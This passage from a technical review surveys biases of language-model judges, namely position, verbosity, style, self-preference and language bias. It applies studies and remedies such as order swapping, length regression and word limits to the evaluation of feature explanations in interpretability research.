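The standard account of position bias in language-model judges is *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023). The researchers mainly wanted to know whether GPT-4 could stand in for human judges. MT-Bench is a set of 80 two-part questions for chatbots. To test the effect of order, the researchers had GPT-3.5 answer the first part of each question twice, which produced pairs of very similar answers. Three judges then compared each pair in both orders.

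| Judge | Same verdict in both orders | Favoured the first answer | Favoured the second answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude-v1 | 23.8% | 75.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-3.5 | 46.2% | 50.0% | 1.2% |
| GPT-4 | 65.0% | 30.0% | 5.0% |

The names of the options mattered as well. When Zheng and colleagues renamed the two assistants in the prompt, the share of pairs on which Claude-v1 favoured the first answer fell from 75.0% to 11.2%, and it now favoured the second answer more often than the first. Claude-v1 had largely been following the name "Assistant A". Labels such as "Description A" could have the same effect on a judge of feature explanations. Swapping the texts while leaving the labels in place can reveal a preference for a position or a label, but not which of the two is responsible.

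Showing GPT-4 three examples of good judgments raised its consistency to 77.5%. But its agreement with human judges hardly changed, so the extra consistency did not make it noticeably more accurate.

### Flip rates of recent judges

Later studies have repeated the swap test on many kinds of text. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) used 1,120 pairs of answers. Norman and colleagues used MT-Bench and a harder set, JudgeBench, where one answer is objectively correct. *LLMAdBench* (2026) used chatbot responses that contain advertising. Zarei, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries*, used summaries of science news, each limited to about a tenth of the article's length.

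| Study | Judge | Verdicts that changed |
|---|---|---|
| *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* | Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite | 25.3% |
| *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* | Llama3-8B | 76.2% |
| Norman and colleagues, MT-Bench | median of 16 judges | 9% |
| Norman and colleagues, JudgeBench | median of 16 judges | 17% |
| *LLMAdBench* | mean of 8 judges | 31.4% |
| Zarei and colleagues | GPT-OSS-120b, best layout | 24% |
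| Zarei and colleagues | DeepSeek-V3.1, worst layout | 53% |

The rates are only roughly comparable, because some studies allow ties and count a switch from a win to a tie as a change. Newer models are not always less biased. On MT-Bench, Norman and colleagues measured a bias of 8.3 points for GPT-5.4, released in March 2026, and 4.5 points for GPT-4o, from 2024. They had switched off the newer models' step-by-step reasoning, which may have made those models look more biased than they are in normal use.

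The other studies are a better guide than *Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026), which contradicts them but used only pairs of identical answers. Two explanations of the same feature are rarely identical. Soumik found a position bias of at most 0.04, on a scale from −1 to 1, in five judges and called it negligible. But his judges could declare a tie, and even the judges in the MT-Bench study always called identical answers a tie. One of Soumik's judges, Gemini 2.5 Flash, had a bias of 12.5 points when Norman and colleagues gave it different answers to compare.

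The favoured position also varies. In *BayesJudge* (2026), which also used summaries, Claude Haiku 4.5 chose whichever text came second both times in 794 of its 908 order-sensitive verdicts, and whichever came first both times in only one. Zarei and colleagues found that the layout of the prompt could reverse a judge's bias. DeepSeek-V3.1 chose the first summary in both orders for 52% of pairs and the second for 1% when the article came before the summaries. When the article came after them, the figures were 7% and 26%. Judges favoured the summary next to the article in seven of eight combinations of judge and layout.

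None of these studies tested feature explanations. The study of news summaries is probably the closest match, because its judges also compared short texts with evidence in the same prompt. Avrahamy and colleagues put the passage first in their prompt, so Description A is next to the evidence. If Gemini-3-Flash behaved like most of the judges in the summary study, it would favour Description A. Because they ran both orders, this bias would have produced extra ties, not false wins. But their ties also include equal ratings, so the number of ties doesn't show how often the order mattered.

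### Pairs that are close in quality

Position bias is strongest when the texts are about equally good. In the MT-Bench study, GPT-4 gave the same verdict in both orders for 67.5% of comparisons between GPT-3.5 and Claude-v1, which were close in ability, and for 98.8% of comparisons between GPT-3.5 and the much weaker LLaMA-13B.

Brocai and Becker (2026), in *Pair Difficulty Matters*, tested whether presentation order affects verdicts more when two texts are close in human rankings. They used 200 school texts that teachers had compared for readability and 200 graded student essays. On the school texts, GPT-5.4-mini gave the same verdict in both orders for 66% of the closest quarter of pairs and 96% of the furthest quarter. All six judges were more consistent on pairs that were further apart, in both sets. *Language Models Should be Used to Surface the Unwritten Code of Science* (2025) found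 a significant but weak version of this pattern in pairs of scientific papers with different review scores.

Zarei and colleagues found that the pairs with flipped verdicts were barely more alike in wording than the others, with an average similarity of 0.876 against 0.868. But nearly all the summaries were close paraphrases, so the study could not show what happens when the texts differ more.

Two short labels for one feature, such as "legal clauses" and "contract language", are often about equally accurate. Swapping the order of the explanations is therefore likely to change the judge's preference in many comparisons, especially between two good explainers.

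Brocai and Becker argue that flips on close pairs do little harm to a ranking. In the Bradley-Terry model, the log-probabilities of the two possible verdicts differ by Δ, the difference between the logarithms of the two texts' strengths. If one text is 1.1 times as strong as the other, Δ is about 0.1, and either verdict fits the model almost equally well. If it is 20 times as strong, Δ is about 3, and a verdict for the weaker text is strong evidence of an error. Across 12 combinations of judge and text set, a judge's consistency on distant pairs had a correlation of 0.90 with how well it reproduced the human ranking. For close pairs, the correlation was only 0.25 and not statistically significant.

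This argument assumes that each text appears equally often in each position. If one explainer's text always comes first, the flips all favor the same explainer. The argument is also weaker when a study compares only two explainers of similar quality, because few pairs may differ enough in quality to determine the result.

### Remedies and their costs

Choosing the order at random for each comparison removes the advantage of either position on average and requires no extra calls to the judge. But single verdicts remain unreliable, and the win rate still shrinks towards 50%.

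A stricter approach is to run both orders and count a win only when the verdicts agree. Zheng and colleagues used this rule, as Avrahamy and colleagues later did for feature explanations. It doubles the number of calls, and the added cost can be an obstacle. In one experiment in *Fairness or Fluency?*, Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026) swapped the order for every judge except GPT-5.1, which they ran only once to save money. To reduce this cost, *Will the Judge Flip?* (2026) uses a judge's internal activations in the first order to predict whether a swap would change its verdict. This requires access to the activations, which companies rarely give for their best models.

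Counting disagreements as ties also discards many verdicts. In the worked example, suppose the judge follows position on 30% of pairs and is otherwise consistent. A wins 42% of the pairs, B wins 28%, and the rest are ties. Dropping the ties gives A the correct 60%, but that figure covers only the pairs on which the judge chose the same explanation in both orders.

Random inconsistency has a different effect under this rule: it makes the ratio of wins larger than the odds on a single call. A judge with no position bias that picks A with probability 0.6 on every call will choose A twice for 36% of pairs and B twice for 16%. The ratio of wins is 2.25, while the odds on a single call are 1.5. The "2–3×" reported by Avrahamy and colleagues is a ratio of this kind, so it could overstate Gemini's preference if many of its verdicts were random.

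Allowing the judge to declare a tie can make its verdicts depend more on the order of presentation. When Zarei and colleagues added an "Equal" option, the share of verdicts that changed with the order rose in six of eight settings. Often the judge picked a winner in one order and "Equal" in the other. DeepSeek-V3.1 used the option on only one of 1,200 pairs with the article first, yet its rate of changed verdicts rose from 53% to 70%.

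The option to call two summaries equal worked better when the judge compared them on separate criteria and first wrote an analysis of each. Together, the option and the analysis cut the rate of changed verdicts by 44% to 65% compared with judging the same criteria without them. But the judge then picked the same winner in both orders for only 9% to 29% of comparisons, and called most of the others equal both times. "Equal" may well be the right answer for near-paraphrases, but a study that relied on this method would need many more pairs.

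Another option is a panel of judges, as *Replacing Judges with Juries* (2024) proposes. Each extra judge adds to the cost, although a panel of small models can be cheaper than one large model. A panel works best when the judges make different mistakes. If they all favour the explanation shown first, the majority will too. Asking one judge repeatedly reduces random inconsistency but doesn't remove position bias unless the order also changes. Yagubyan found that the majority needed 11 votes, on average, to match the result of all 50 runs 95% of the time.

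### Separate scores

Judges can avoid the problem of order by scoring each text alone, but only if each text has its own prompt. When Zheng and colleagues asked GPT-4 to score both answers in one prompt, its consistency fell from 65.0% to 51.2%. With separate prompts, GPT-4's scores agreed with human experts about as often as its direct comparisons did (roughly 85% of the time, excluding ties), but the scores produced more ties.

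Separate scores also seem less affected by irrelevant features of the answers. In *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025) rewrote the losing answers in a set of MT-Bench pairs to sound more assertive, wordier or more flattering. The rewritten answers won about 35% of direct comparisons but only 9% of comparisons based on separate scores. The direct comparisons combined results from both presentation orders, so position bias does not explain the difference.

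In another test, Tripathi and colleagues used pairs of answers that followed their instructions equally well and differed only in such traits. When judges scored each answer separately, they gave tied scores to 85% to 93% of pairs, depending on the judge, but when they compared the answers directly, they declared ties for only 2% to 7%. A judge comparing two equally accurate feature labels might likewise pick the more confident one.

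Some of this robustness may come from a coarse scale, which hides small real differences as well as irrelevant ones. Direct comparison is still better at finding small differences, as in the study of best-of-N decisions, but separate scores help check whether a difference is large enough to matter.

Scoring explanations separately can also fail. In *MM-JudgeBias*, Lee, Park and Im (2026) had models score answers to questions about images, then score them again with each image replaced by a black one. On average, GPT-5.1's scores fell by only 19% of the largest possible drop, while Gemini 3 Pro's fell by 91%. GPT-5.1 evidently gave many answers credit without checking them against the image. A judge of feature explanations could likewise reward a plausible label without looking closely at the activations.

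### Circular preferences

A judge can pass every swap test and still have intransitive preferences, which can't be turned into a ranking, such as preferring A to B, B to C, and C to A. Suppose three explainers form such a cycle and each beats the next 60% of the time. Which explainer comes out ahead then depends on the baseline. With B as the baseline, A has a win rate of 60% and C has 40%. With C as the baseline, B comes out ahead of A, and with A as the baseline, C comes out ahead of B. A Bradley-Terry model fitted to all three pairings would hide the cycle by giving the explainers equal strengths.

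Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, looked for intransitive verdicts on chatbot answers. GPT-4-Turbo gave them for 4% to 8% of instructions, and GPT-3.5-Turbo for 21% to 23%. GPT-4-Turbo gave them most often when the three chatbots being compared were similar in ability. Position bias was a major cause but not the only one. When the researchers averaged the verdicts from both presentation orders and combined all the instructions, no complete cycles remained among the 20 chatbots, but the ranking still depended on which chatbot was the baseline.

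One recommended method is to compare every chatbot with every other and fit a Bradley-Terry model, which raised the correlation with a ranking based on human votes from 95.0% to 96.4%. Adding one chatbot to a leaderboard of 20 this way takes 19 sets of comparisons, while a faster method that picks opponents of similar strength takes five. Studies of feature explanations usually compare only a few explainers, so testing every pair is practical. A study that compares a new explainer with two rivals, but never compares the rivals with each other, cannot detect circular preferences, where A beats B, B beats C and C beats A.

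Circles seem rare once a study removes verdicts that depend on order. Zarei and colleagues found them in at most 1.7% of the sets of three summaries for which the judge had a stable winner in every pair, but in the worst case only 117 of 800 sets met that condition. Brocai and Becker found no complete circles. Much more often, their judges tied A with B and B with C but preferred A to C. These verdicts can be sensible, because two differences that are each too small to notice can add up to a noticeable one.

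## Length and style

Swapping the order of two explanations shows whether order affects the verdict, but a judge may still favour the longer one in either position just because it is longer. Verbosity bias is a judge's tendency to favour the longer text when the extra length adds no correct information. Style bias is a judge's tendency to favour a format or manner of writing, such as bullet points or a confident tone, when the content is the same.

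A longer explanation can also be the better one. Suppose one explainer labels a feature "legal clauses" and another labels it "words and phrases that appear in the text of legal clauses". The extra words add nothing, so a judge who prefers the longer label for its length has a verbosity bias. But if the longer label were "legal clauses about ending a contract", the extra words would add a claim. That label would be better for a feature that responds only to such clauses, and worse for one that responds to legal clauses in general. Researchers therefore can't measure bias by how often the longer text wins unless they know what the extra words add.

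### Human judges also favour length

*AlpacaFarm* (Dubois, Li and colleagues, 2023) used 13 combinations of OpenAI models and prompts to simulate crowd workers who compare chatbot answers. The human workers preferred the longer answer 62% of the time, and the simulated workers 64%. The human workers preferred answers with lists 69% of the time, and the simulated workers 63%.

The longer answers may have been better, which would justify some of this preference. But if people also favour length for its own sake, a model judge can agree well with them and still have a verbosity bias.

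The preference for longer text also affects what researchers select using these judgments. When Dubois and colleagues used a model trained on preference data to pick the best of 16 answers, the average length rose from 278 to 570 characters. Researchers who choose an explainer's prompt by its win rate could likewise end up with longer descriptions.

### Pairs with the same content

To separate bias from a deserved preference, Soumik built 375 pairs of answers, most of them with equal content. For 50 pairs testing verbosity, Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote an answer and then an expanded version meant to add no new facts. The short versions averaged 64 words and the expanded ones 178. For 50 pairs testing style, the same model wrote each answer both as plain prose and in markdown, a notation for headings, bullet points and bold type. The judges saw each of these pairs in both orders. The remaining pairs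 tested position bias, self-preference and the effect of cutting an answer short.

The right verdict on the verbosity and style pairs is a tie, so any consistent preference counts as bias. The score is

b = P(judge picks the longer or formatted answer) − P(judge picks the other one)

The style bias runs from −1 to 1. A value of 0.76 could mean that the judge chose markdown in 88% of comparisons and prose in 12%, or that it chose markdown in 76% and declared a tie in the rest.

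| Judge | Style bias | Verbosity bias | Verbosity bias with step-by-step reasoning | Verbosity bias with combined remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.76 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.32 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.72 | 0.24 | 0.32 | 0.36 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.68 | −0.12 | 0.06 | 0.14 |
| Llama 3.3-70B | 0.40 | 0.44 | 0.46 | 0.56 |
| GPT-4o | 0.10 | −0.04 | 0.26 | 0.28 |

Four of the five judges strongly favoured markdown. To find out whether people do too, Soumik and one volunteer each rated 30 of the style pairs. They chose markdown 57% of the time, while the same four judges chose it for 73% to 97% of these pairs. The two people agreed on only about half the pairs, so their ratings are a rough benchmark, but the gap is large. The bias also depended on the subject. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 chose markdown every time for mathematical answers, while Claude had no overall preference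 in creative writing. Headings and lists may help with technical material, so some of the measured style bias could be a reasonable preference.

The verbosity results are less certain. With 50 pairs, the standard error of a score near zero can be as high as 0.14, so the negative scores of Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o are compatible with no bias, while those of Llama and Gemini 2.5 Pro are too high to be. Also, in 16 of the 50 pairs, the "expanded" version was shorter than the original. Soumik scored these pairs by actual length, but their longer text is not a padded copy of the shorter one.

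In 25 further pairs, one answer was complete and the other stopped after about 40% of the text. The judges chose the complete answer 88% to 100% of the time. A judge that always picked the longer text would also do well on this test, so the results need to be read together with those from the padded pairs. Across both tests, Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o favored longer answers when the extra length added content, but not when it was padding.

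Asking the judge to reason step by step before its verdict reduced style bias most consistently. It lowered the score from 0.68 to 0.49 for Claude and from 0.76 to 0.60 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Swapping the order changed style bias by no more than 0.06, which is expected because the formatting moves with the text.

No remedy reduced verbosity bias for every judge, and step-by-step reasoning raised the verbosity score for four of the five. The combined remedy, which adds scores on five criteria and an order swap, raised Claude's verbosity score from −0.12 to 0.14, but it also raised Claude's agreement with human judges on MT-Bench from 58.0% to 69.5%. A judge can therefore agree more with humans without favouring length less.

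Soumik ran these tests between April and June 2025, and newer models have since replaced all five judges. The figures still show how much judges can differ. A researcher who plans to use a current model as a judge would need to test it on padded and reformatted copies of real feature explanations.

Formatting is easier to fix. Feature labels of a few words rarely contain headings or bullet points, but longer descriptions can, and one explainer may list themes where another writes a sentence. Soumik recommends putting all texts into the same format before judging. This takes little effort for feature explanations, but it doesn't remove differences in tone, which Tripathi and colleagues found can also sway a judge.

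### Apparent information

Judges may respond more to how much a text seems to contain than to its length. In *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*, Hu, Song and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 compare its own normal answers with altered ones. Answers pasted three times in a row lost more often than they won, and answers full of broad, unrelated detail also lost. Answers written to be thorough won, while those written to be brief lost. The researchers conclude that length helps mainly by adding information, and that obvious faults can outweigh that benefit.

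Preferring the more informative answer is a problem when the judge doesn't check whether the added information is true. *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* (2026) describes this "informativeness bias" in models that judge answers about images. In one existing set of comparisons, the more informative answer was the wrong choice in only 32% of pairs, and judges were right more than 65% of the time. When the researchers removed pairs until the more informative answer was wrong in half of them, accuracy fell to just above chance. For both results to hold, the judges must have chosen the more informative answer in most of the pairs where it was wrong. Their accuracy was higher on the original set because that answer was usually right.

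In MM-JudgeBias, Lee and colleagues tested filler directly by adding redundant sentences to 200 answers to questions about images, without changing the meaning. Five models compared each padded answer with the original in both orders, and the researchers measured how often the models chose the original. A separate test measured how often the models kept their preference between two good answers when the order changed. Choosing at random would score about 50% on either test. The models did worse on the filler test than on the order test, and some strongly favoured the padded answers. A study of feature explanations that controls only for order may therefore leave the larger bias in place.

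One large study, by contrast, concludes that verbosity bias has become small. Norman and colleagues measured the correlation between the verdict and the difference in length between two MT-Bench answers, and found at most about 0.01 for all 21 of their judges. But MT-Bench has 2,391 pairs, and random variation alone would typically produce correlations of about 0.02 in a sample of that size. Values this close to zero are surprising even for unbiased judges, who should still prefer longer answers when those are better. The values may reflect how the correlation was computed more than how the judges behaved. The study also didn't control for other differences between the answers, so a preference for padding could be offset by a tendency for longer answers to be worse.

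For news summaries, by contrast, Zarei and colleagues found that the longer summary won about 74% of decided comparisons, and the correlation between length and verdict was about 0.25. The winner was only 13 or 14 words longer on average. These summaries were also uncontrolled, and a longer summary can cover more of the article, so the 74% is not a pure measure of bias. Still, as with position bias, this study is probably the closest match to judging feature explanations.

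### Correcting a win rate for length

Researchers can try to remove the effect of length after the judging. The usual method is a logistic regression, which models the log-odds of a win:

log(P / (1 − P)) = (quality difference) + g × (length difference)

P is the probability that explainer A's text wins, and g measures how much the judge's preference shifts as A's text gets longer relative to B's. The regression estimates g from comparisons with different gaps in length. Setting the length difference to zero gives the predicted win rate for texts of equal length.

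Suppose A wins 64% of comparisons and its longer texts account for 0.4 on the log-odds scale. The calculation is:

- raw log-odds: log(0.64/0.36) ≈ 0.575
- without the length term: 0.575 − 0.4 = 0.175
- corrected win rate: 1/(1 + e^(−0.175)) ≈ 54%

A's lead over 50% falls from 14 points to about 4. With 200 independent comparisons, a 4-point lead could easily be chance. In a real study the length difference varies from pair to pair, so researchers would make the prediction for each pair and average the results.

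In *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024) applied this method to AlpacaEval, which compares chatbots' answers to 805 instructions with those of a baseline model. Their regression also has a term for the difficulty of each instruction, and it limits the effect of very large gaps in length. When they told GPT-4 Turbo to be concise or to give as much detail as possible, its raw win rate against its own normal answers ranged from 22.9% to 64.3%. The correction narrowed this range to 41.9% to 51.6%. It also raised the rank correlation between AlpacaEval and a leaderboard based on human votes, from 0.94 to 0.98.

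The method needs the two explainers' outputs to overlap somewhat in length. If explainer A always writes 50 words and B always writes five, the length difference is the same in every comparison. The regression then cannot separate the effects of quality and length on A's lead, and the corrected win rate depends on the modelling assumptions. This problem can easily arise in studies of feature explanations, because an explainer's prompt often fixes the length of its output.

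A simpler check is to report A's win rate separately for comparisons where its text is longer and those where it is shorter. Dubois and colleagues found that averaging the two win rates also made AlpacaEval less sensitive to length, though the regression reduced the sensitivity more. The average becomes unstable when either group is small.

### When the correction removes real information

The regression treats every advantage that comes with length as bias, which is wrong when the longer text wins because it contains more true information. For the neuron that responds to both trains and invertebrates, "trains and invertebrates" should beat "trains". If a study contains many such neurons, the regression will estimate a large g and underrate the fuller descriptions.

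Hu and colleagues tested the correction on answers that GPT-4 wrote under three prompts, again using GPT-4's normal answers as the baseline. Human judges and a model judge compared the answers. In a second comparison, they replaced each baseline answer with one of similar length, drawn from sets that GPT-4 had written to fit 200-word length ranges. The table gives the win rates of the prompted answers.

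| Prompt | Humans | Model judge, raw | Model judge, corrected by regression | Humans, similar lengths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concise | 10.8% | 16.0% | 35.2% | 29.6% |
| Detailed | 61.6% | 65.8% | 54.1% | 56.0% |
| Detailed, relevant and logical | 66.7% | 70.2% | 49.4% | 58.9% |

The regression moved the model judge's results further from the human ones for all three prompts. Hu and colleagues treat this as a fault in the method, but the human judges may also have favored longer answers, so their raw preferences cannot be assumed to be unbiased. The comparison at similar lengths is more informative. For the prompt that asked for detail, relevance and logic, just over half of the lead among human judges remained once the lengths were similar, while the regression removed all of it. The baseline answers had also changed, so the two results are not perfectly comparable, but the regression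 seems to have removed some of the real difference in quality.

These results are compatible with what Dubois and colleagues reported, that the correction improved the match to human votes. A rank correlation depends only on the order of the chatbots, so the correction can improve the order and still give a misleading win rate for one of them.

The correction can also reward bad short texts. Dubois and colleagues cut GPT-4's answers down to a few characters, except those that compared well with the baseline and were about the same length as it. The regression attributed the losses to length and raised the win rate from 3.7% to 25.9%. A penalty on large length effects reduced this to 12.2%. An explainer could benefit in the same way if it wrote "nouns" for every feature it failed to understand and a full description for the rest.

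### A short label and a long one

Chatbot answers can contain obvious padding, but an added clause in a feature label usually changes which inputs the label covers, and its effect depends on the feature.

Suppose a judge is comparing the labels "rivers" and "rivers, lakes and canals", and that in a set of 100,000 passages, 1,000 mention rivers and another 1,500 mention lakes or canals but no rivers. One possible feature responds only to rivers. Another responds to all three, but slightly more to rivers. For either feature, the ten highest-activating passages shown to the judge could all be about rivers, and both labels would fit all ten.

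The table shows the correlation of each label with each feature over the whole set, counting a feature simply as on or off.

| Label | Feature responds to rivers only | Feature responds to rivers, lakes and canals |
|---|---|---|
| "rivers" | 1.00 | 0.63 |
| "rivers, lakes and canals" | 0.63 | 1.00 |

The added words lower precision for the feature that responds only to rivers and raise recall for the other feature. A judge with a verbosity bias would choose the longer label both times and be right once. Removing the bias would not give the judge better evidence, because the ten passages look the same in both cases.

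Added words can also narrow a label. "Rivers in flood" is longer than "rivers" but covers fewer passages, and like "golden retriever" in the dog example, it can win if all the passages shown fit it. A preference for length can therefore make labels either too broad or too narrow, because it favours extra claims of both kinds, and the top passages will often not show which claims are false.

Showing the judge a few well-chosen passages would help more than correcting for length. The labels "rivers" and "rivers, lakes and canals" differ only on passages that mention lakes or canals but not rivers. A small random sample will rarely include such a passage, but researchers can search for them, and the feature's activations on even a handful would usually show the judge which label is better.

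Even a judge without verbosity bias can favour long descriptions if its instructions give them an advantage. One example is Avrahamy and colleagues' rule that one fitting theme is enough.

### Word limits

If all explanations are the same length, no correction for length is needed, but models often miss the length they are asked for. When Zarei and colleagues gave four models a target length for each summary, the share of first drafts within 10% of the target ranged from 60% for GPT-OSS-120b to 7% for GLM-4.5-Air.

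They therefore enforced the limit with a program that counted the words in each draft and sent the model the difference from the target. The model then revised the summary until it fit. Only four of the 800 summaries were still outside the range after 100 attempts. With the limit enforced, the longer summary won 57% of decided comparisons, down from 74%, and the average length difference between winner and loser shrank to about one word.

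The judges were still unreliable when the summaries were equal in length. The high rates of order-dependent verdicts in this study come from the length-controlled summaries, so a study that limits length still has to present each pair in both orders. The researchers suggest that judges rely on position when little else distinguishes two texts.

A length limit creates another problem for feature explanations, because features differ in how many words they need. Three words may be enough for a feature that responds to plural nouns, but a neuron with several unrelated functions may need thirty. A low maximum would force explainers to leave out some of those functions, and the comparison would no longer show which explainer could have found them. A fixed target such as thirty words would force an explainer with a correct three-word label to pad it or add claims that may be false.

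A maximum word count is safer than a target, and comparing explainers at several maximums is more informative than using one. If an explainer wins at 5, 15 and 50 words, its lead is unlikely to come from length. If it wins only at 50, researchers can check whether its extra clauses are true by looking at passages that match only those clauses.

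## Which judge, and how well it detects false explanations

The third premise is that the judge can tell a true explanation from a false one. A judge that is unaffected by the order or length of the explanations might still choose the false one, because it misreads the evidence or because the false text sounds more convincing. How often this happens depends on the judge and the question it has to answer.

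### Self-preference

Self-preference is a model judge's tendency to overrate text that it or a similar model wrote. It matters for feature explanations when two explainers use different language models and one of those models is from the judge's family. If Gemini compares descriptions by Gemini and Llama, some of Gemini's wins may be due to self-preference. Swapping the order of the descriptions doesn't remove this advantage, because it depends on which model wrote each one. The risk is lower when one model writes all the explanations. In Lee and colleagues' study, the same model received all five competing prompts, so even a model judge would have had no author to favour.

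The usual explanation for self-preference is that judges like text they find predictable. A language model gives every possible next token a probability, and perplexity measures how surprising a whole text is to the model:

perplexity = exp(−(1/n) × Σ log pᵢ)

where pᵢ is the probability of the i-th of n tokens, given everything before it. A two-token label whose tokens have probabilities of 0.5 and 0.08 has a perplexity of 5, as if the model had faced five equally likely options each time. Models write by picking tokens they consider likely, so a model's own text usually has low perplexity for it, and so does text by models with similar training. *LLM-Evaluation Tropes* (2025), a guide to common problems with model judges, describes them as "effectively equating textual quality with per-token likelihood". A judge like this would also mark down an accurate label with unusual wording, whoever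 wrote it.

A model may prefer its own text because that text is better. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (2025) used tasks with known right answers and found that stronger models preferred their own answers more, but largely because those answers were better. Models still voted for their own wrong answers, mainly on questions where they had performed badly.

That last result points to a risk in judging feature explanations. Suppose a model reads a neuron's top passages and writes "legal clauses", but the neuron responds to negation in formal writing. If the same model then judges the explanations using the same passages, it will probably repeat the mistake, even if it has no bias toward its own style.

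### Measuring self-preference against a control

A lenient judge passes a lot of bad work, including its own, so measuring self-preference requires a comparison with how it judges other writers. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, had 12 models judge their own and one another's work against lists of requirements. For each judge and writer, they measured how often the judge marked a requirement as met when the writer had failed it. They then divided the judge's rate for its own work by its average rate for unrelated models' work, so a ratio of 1 means no self-preference.

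The table gives the ratio for the largest model in each family and for GPT-5. In IFEval, a program checks whether responses follow simple instructions such as "no commas", and in LiveCodeBench, a program runs tests on code. HealthBench uses human-written criteria for medical conversations. Some of these criteria are subjective, so the researchers used the majority vote of five model judges as the right answer.

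| Judge | IFEval | LiveCodeBench | HealthBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 1.47 | 20.15 | 1.54 |
| GPT-oss-120B | 1.30 | 5.97 | 1.00 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.98 | 1.78 | 0.93 |
| Qwen 3 235B | 1.30 | 0.83 | 1.12 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 1.12 | 1.34 | 0.71 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 1.08 | 1.03 | 1.10 |

Most ratios are above 1, even where the requirements leave no room for opinion, but on IFEval only two of the 12 judges had ratios significantly different from 1. GPT-5's ratio of 20 is partly due to a small denominator, since GPT-5 judged 97% of the code tests correctly and so seldom passed failing code by unrelated models. Another possible reason is that a strong model's mistakes are harder to spot. Pombal and colleagues checked this by grouping the code by how hard it was to judge, and GPT-5's ratio was still about 14 in the two hardest groups.

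Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, used a stricter control. They took questions on which the judge's own answer was worse than a reference answer, and measured the probability that the judge voted for its own answer anyway. They then replaced that answer with one by another model that was also worse than the reference, and measured the probability again. Self-preference is the difference:

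P(votes for its own worse answer) − P(votes for another model's worse answer)

Across 37,448 comparisons, only 10.4% of the apparent self-preference remained after this subtraction. The rest came mostly from errors on hard questions, which the judges would have made whoever wrote the answer. Llama-3.1-8B, for instance, gave its own worse answers to general instructions an average probability of 39.1%, but only 6.8 points of that exceeded the control. GPT-4 was less likely to vote for its own worse news summaries than for other models' worse ones. Larger models tended to show more real self-preference. For Qwen2.5-72B on mathematics problems, 20 of the original 54 points remained.

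These results are closer to Pombal and colleagues' than they first appear. If a judge votes for its own worse answers 40% of the time and for other models' worse answers 36% of the time, only the 4-point difference, a tenth of the apparent self-preference, is real. The ratio of the two rates is 1.11, close to the 12 judges' average of about 1.14 on IFEval. Self-preference therefore seems to be real but usually modest, though it is large for some judges and tasks.

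Head-to-head comparison may be the format most prone to self-preference. Pombal and colleagues gave the open models on IFEval the same criteria in several formats, and self-preference was much stronger when a judge compared two answers directly than when it scored them or checked one requirement at a time. Position bias doesn't explain this, because they ran each comparison in both orders. They suggest that a judge may recognise its own answer more easily when it sees another model's answer beside it. Self-preference was also linked to how well a judge recognises its own text and to the length of the text, and less to perplexity. A label of two or three words gives few clues about who wrote it, so self-preference may be weaker for short labels than for chatbot answers, but neither study tested this.

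*LLM-Evaluation Tropes* recommends reserving one model family for judging and not using it in the systems being tested, though families with overlapping training data may still share preferences. In Pombal and colleagues' tests, a majority vote of five judges from different families reduced self-preference but did not eliminate it. Asking the judge to reason first is less dependable. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* reports that long reasoning reduces harmful self-preference, but Roytburg and colleagues found that reasoning increased self-preference for some models, including several from the Qwen family.

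Another simple check is to run the comparison twice, once with a judge from each explainer's model family. If each judge favours the explainer from its own family, researchers can compare the two results to see how much one explainer's lead depends on the choice of judge.

### Language bias

In January 2026, Zhou and colleagues used answers in different languages to test whether predictability alone explains judges' preferences. If it did, judges would have no preference between equally predictable texts. The researchers used 11,478 multiple-choice questions in English and 14 other languages, and had seven judges choose between the right answer and a wrong one. In one set of tests, one answer was in English and the other was not. They told the judges in the prompt to ignore the language.

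Most judges favoured English answers when the question was in English, whether or not the answer was right. When the question was in another language, Aya Expanse 32B still nearly always favoured English, while M-Prometheus-14B nearly always favoured the language of the question.

The researchers then measured each answer's perplexity, or how poorly M-Prometheus predicted its text. The difference in perplexity between two answers correlated with the judge's preference at only about −0.3 to −0.4, so it accounted for roughly 9% to 16% of the variation. Perplexity's true share may be higher, because the researchers had to rewrite each answer in the judge's style before measuring it, which added noise. Language also affected the preference independently of perplexity, especially for less common languages such as Yoruba. Low perplexity therefore looks like one of several causes of bias.

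Feature explanations are usually in English, so a judge will rarely have to compare explanations in different languages. But Zhou and colleagues also found that judges were less accurate when both answers were in the same less common language, and some open models were close to guessing in Swahili and Yoruba. A judge may therefore be unreliable on explanations of features that respond to text in those languages, even when the explanations are in English. Telling judges to ignore language failed, so telling them to ignore length, as Avrahamy and colleagues' prompt does, may not work either.

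### Where model judges and people disagree

In *Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis*, Wedgwood, Yadav and Smith (2026) searched for traits that influence LLM judges' verdicts without choosing the traits in advance. Most studies of bias test for a bias the researchers already suspect. They collected 27,734 pairs of chatbot answers that people had already compared, and had GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash judge the same pairs. An SAE trained on the differences between paired answers picked out 32 recurring kinds of difference. A language model described each one, and 18 of the descriptions passed a test on other pairs.

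The three judges agreed with people on 68% to 70.5% of pairs and with one another on about 82%. This looks like evidence of a shared taste that people lack, but noise alone could produce the same figures. Suppose every pair has a better answer, which each model finds 90% of the time and people find 75% of the time, with independent errors. The expected rates of agreement are:

- two models: 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82%
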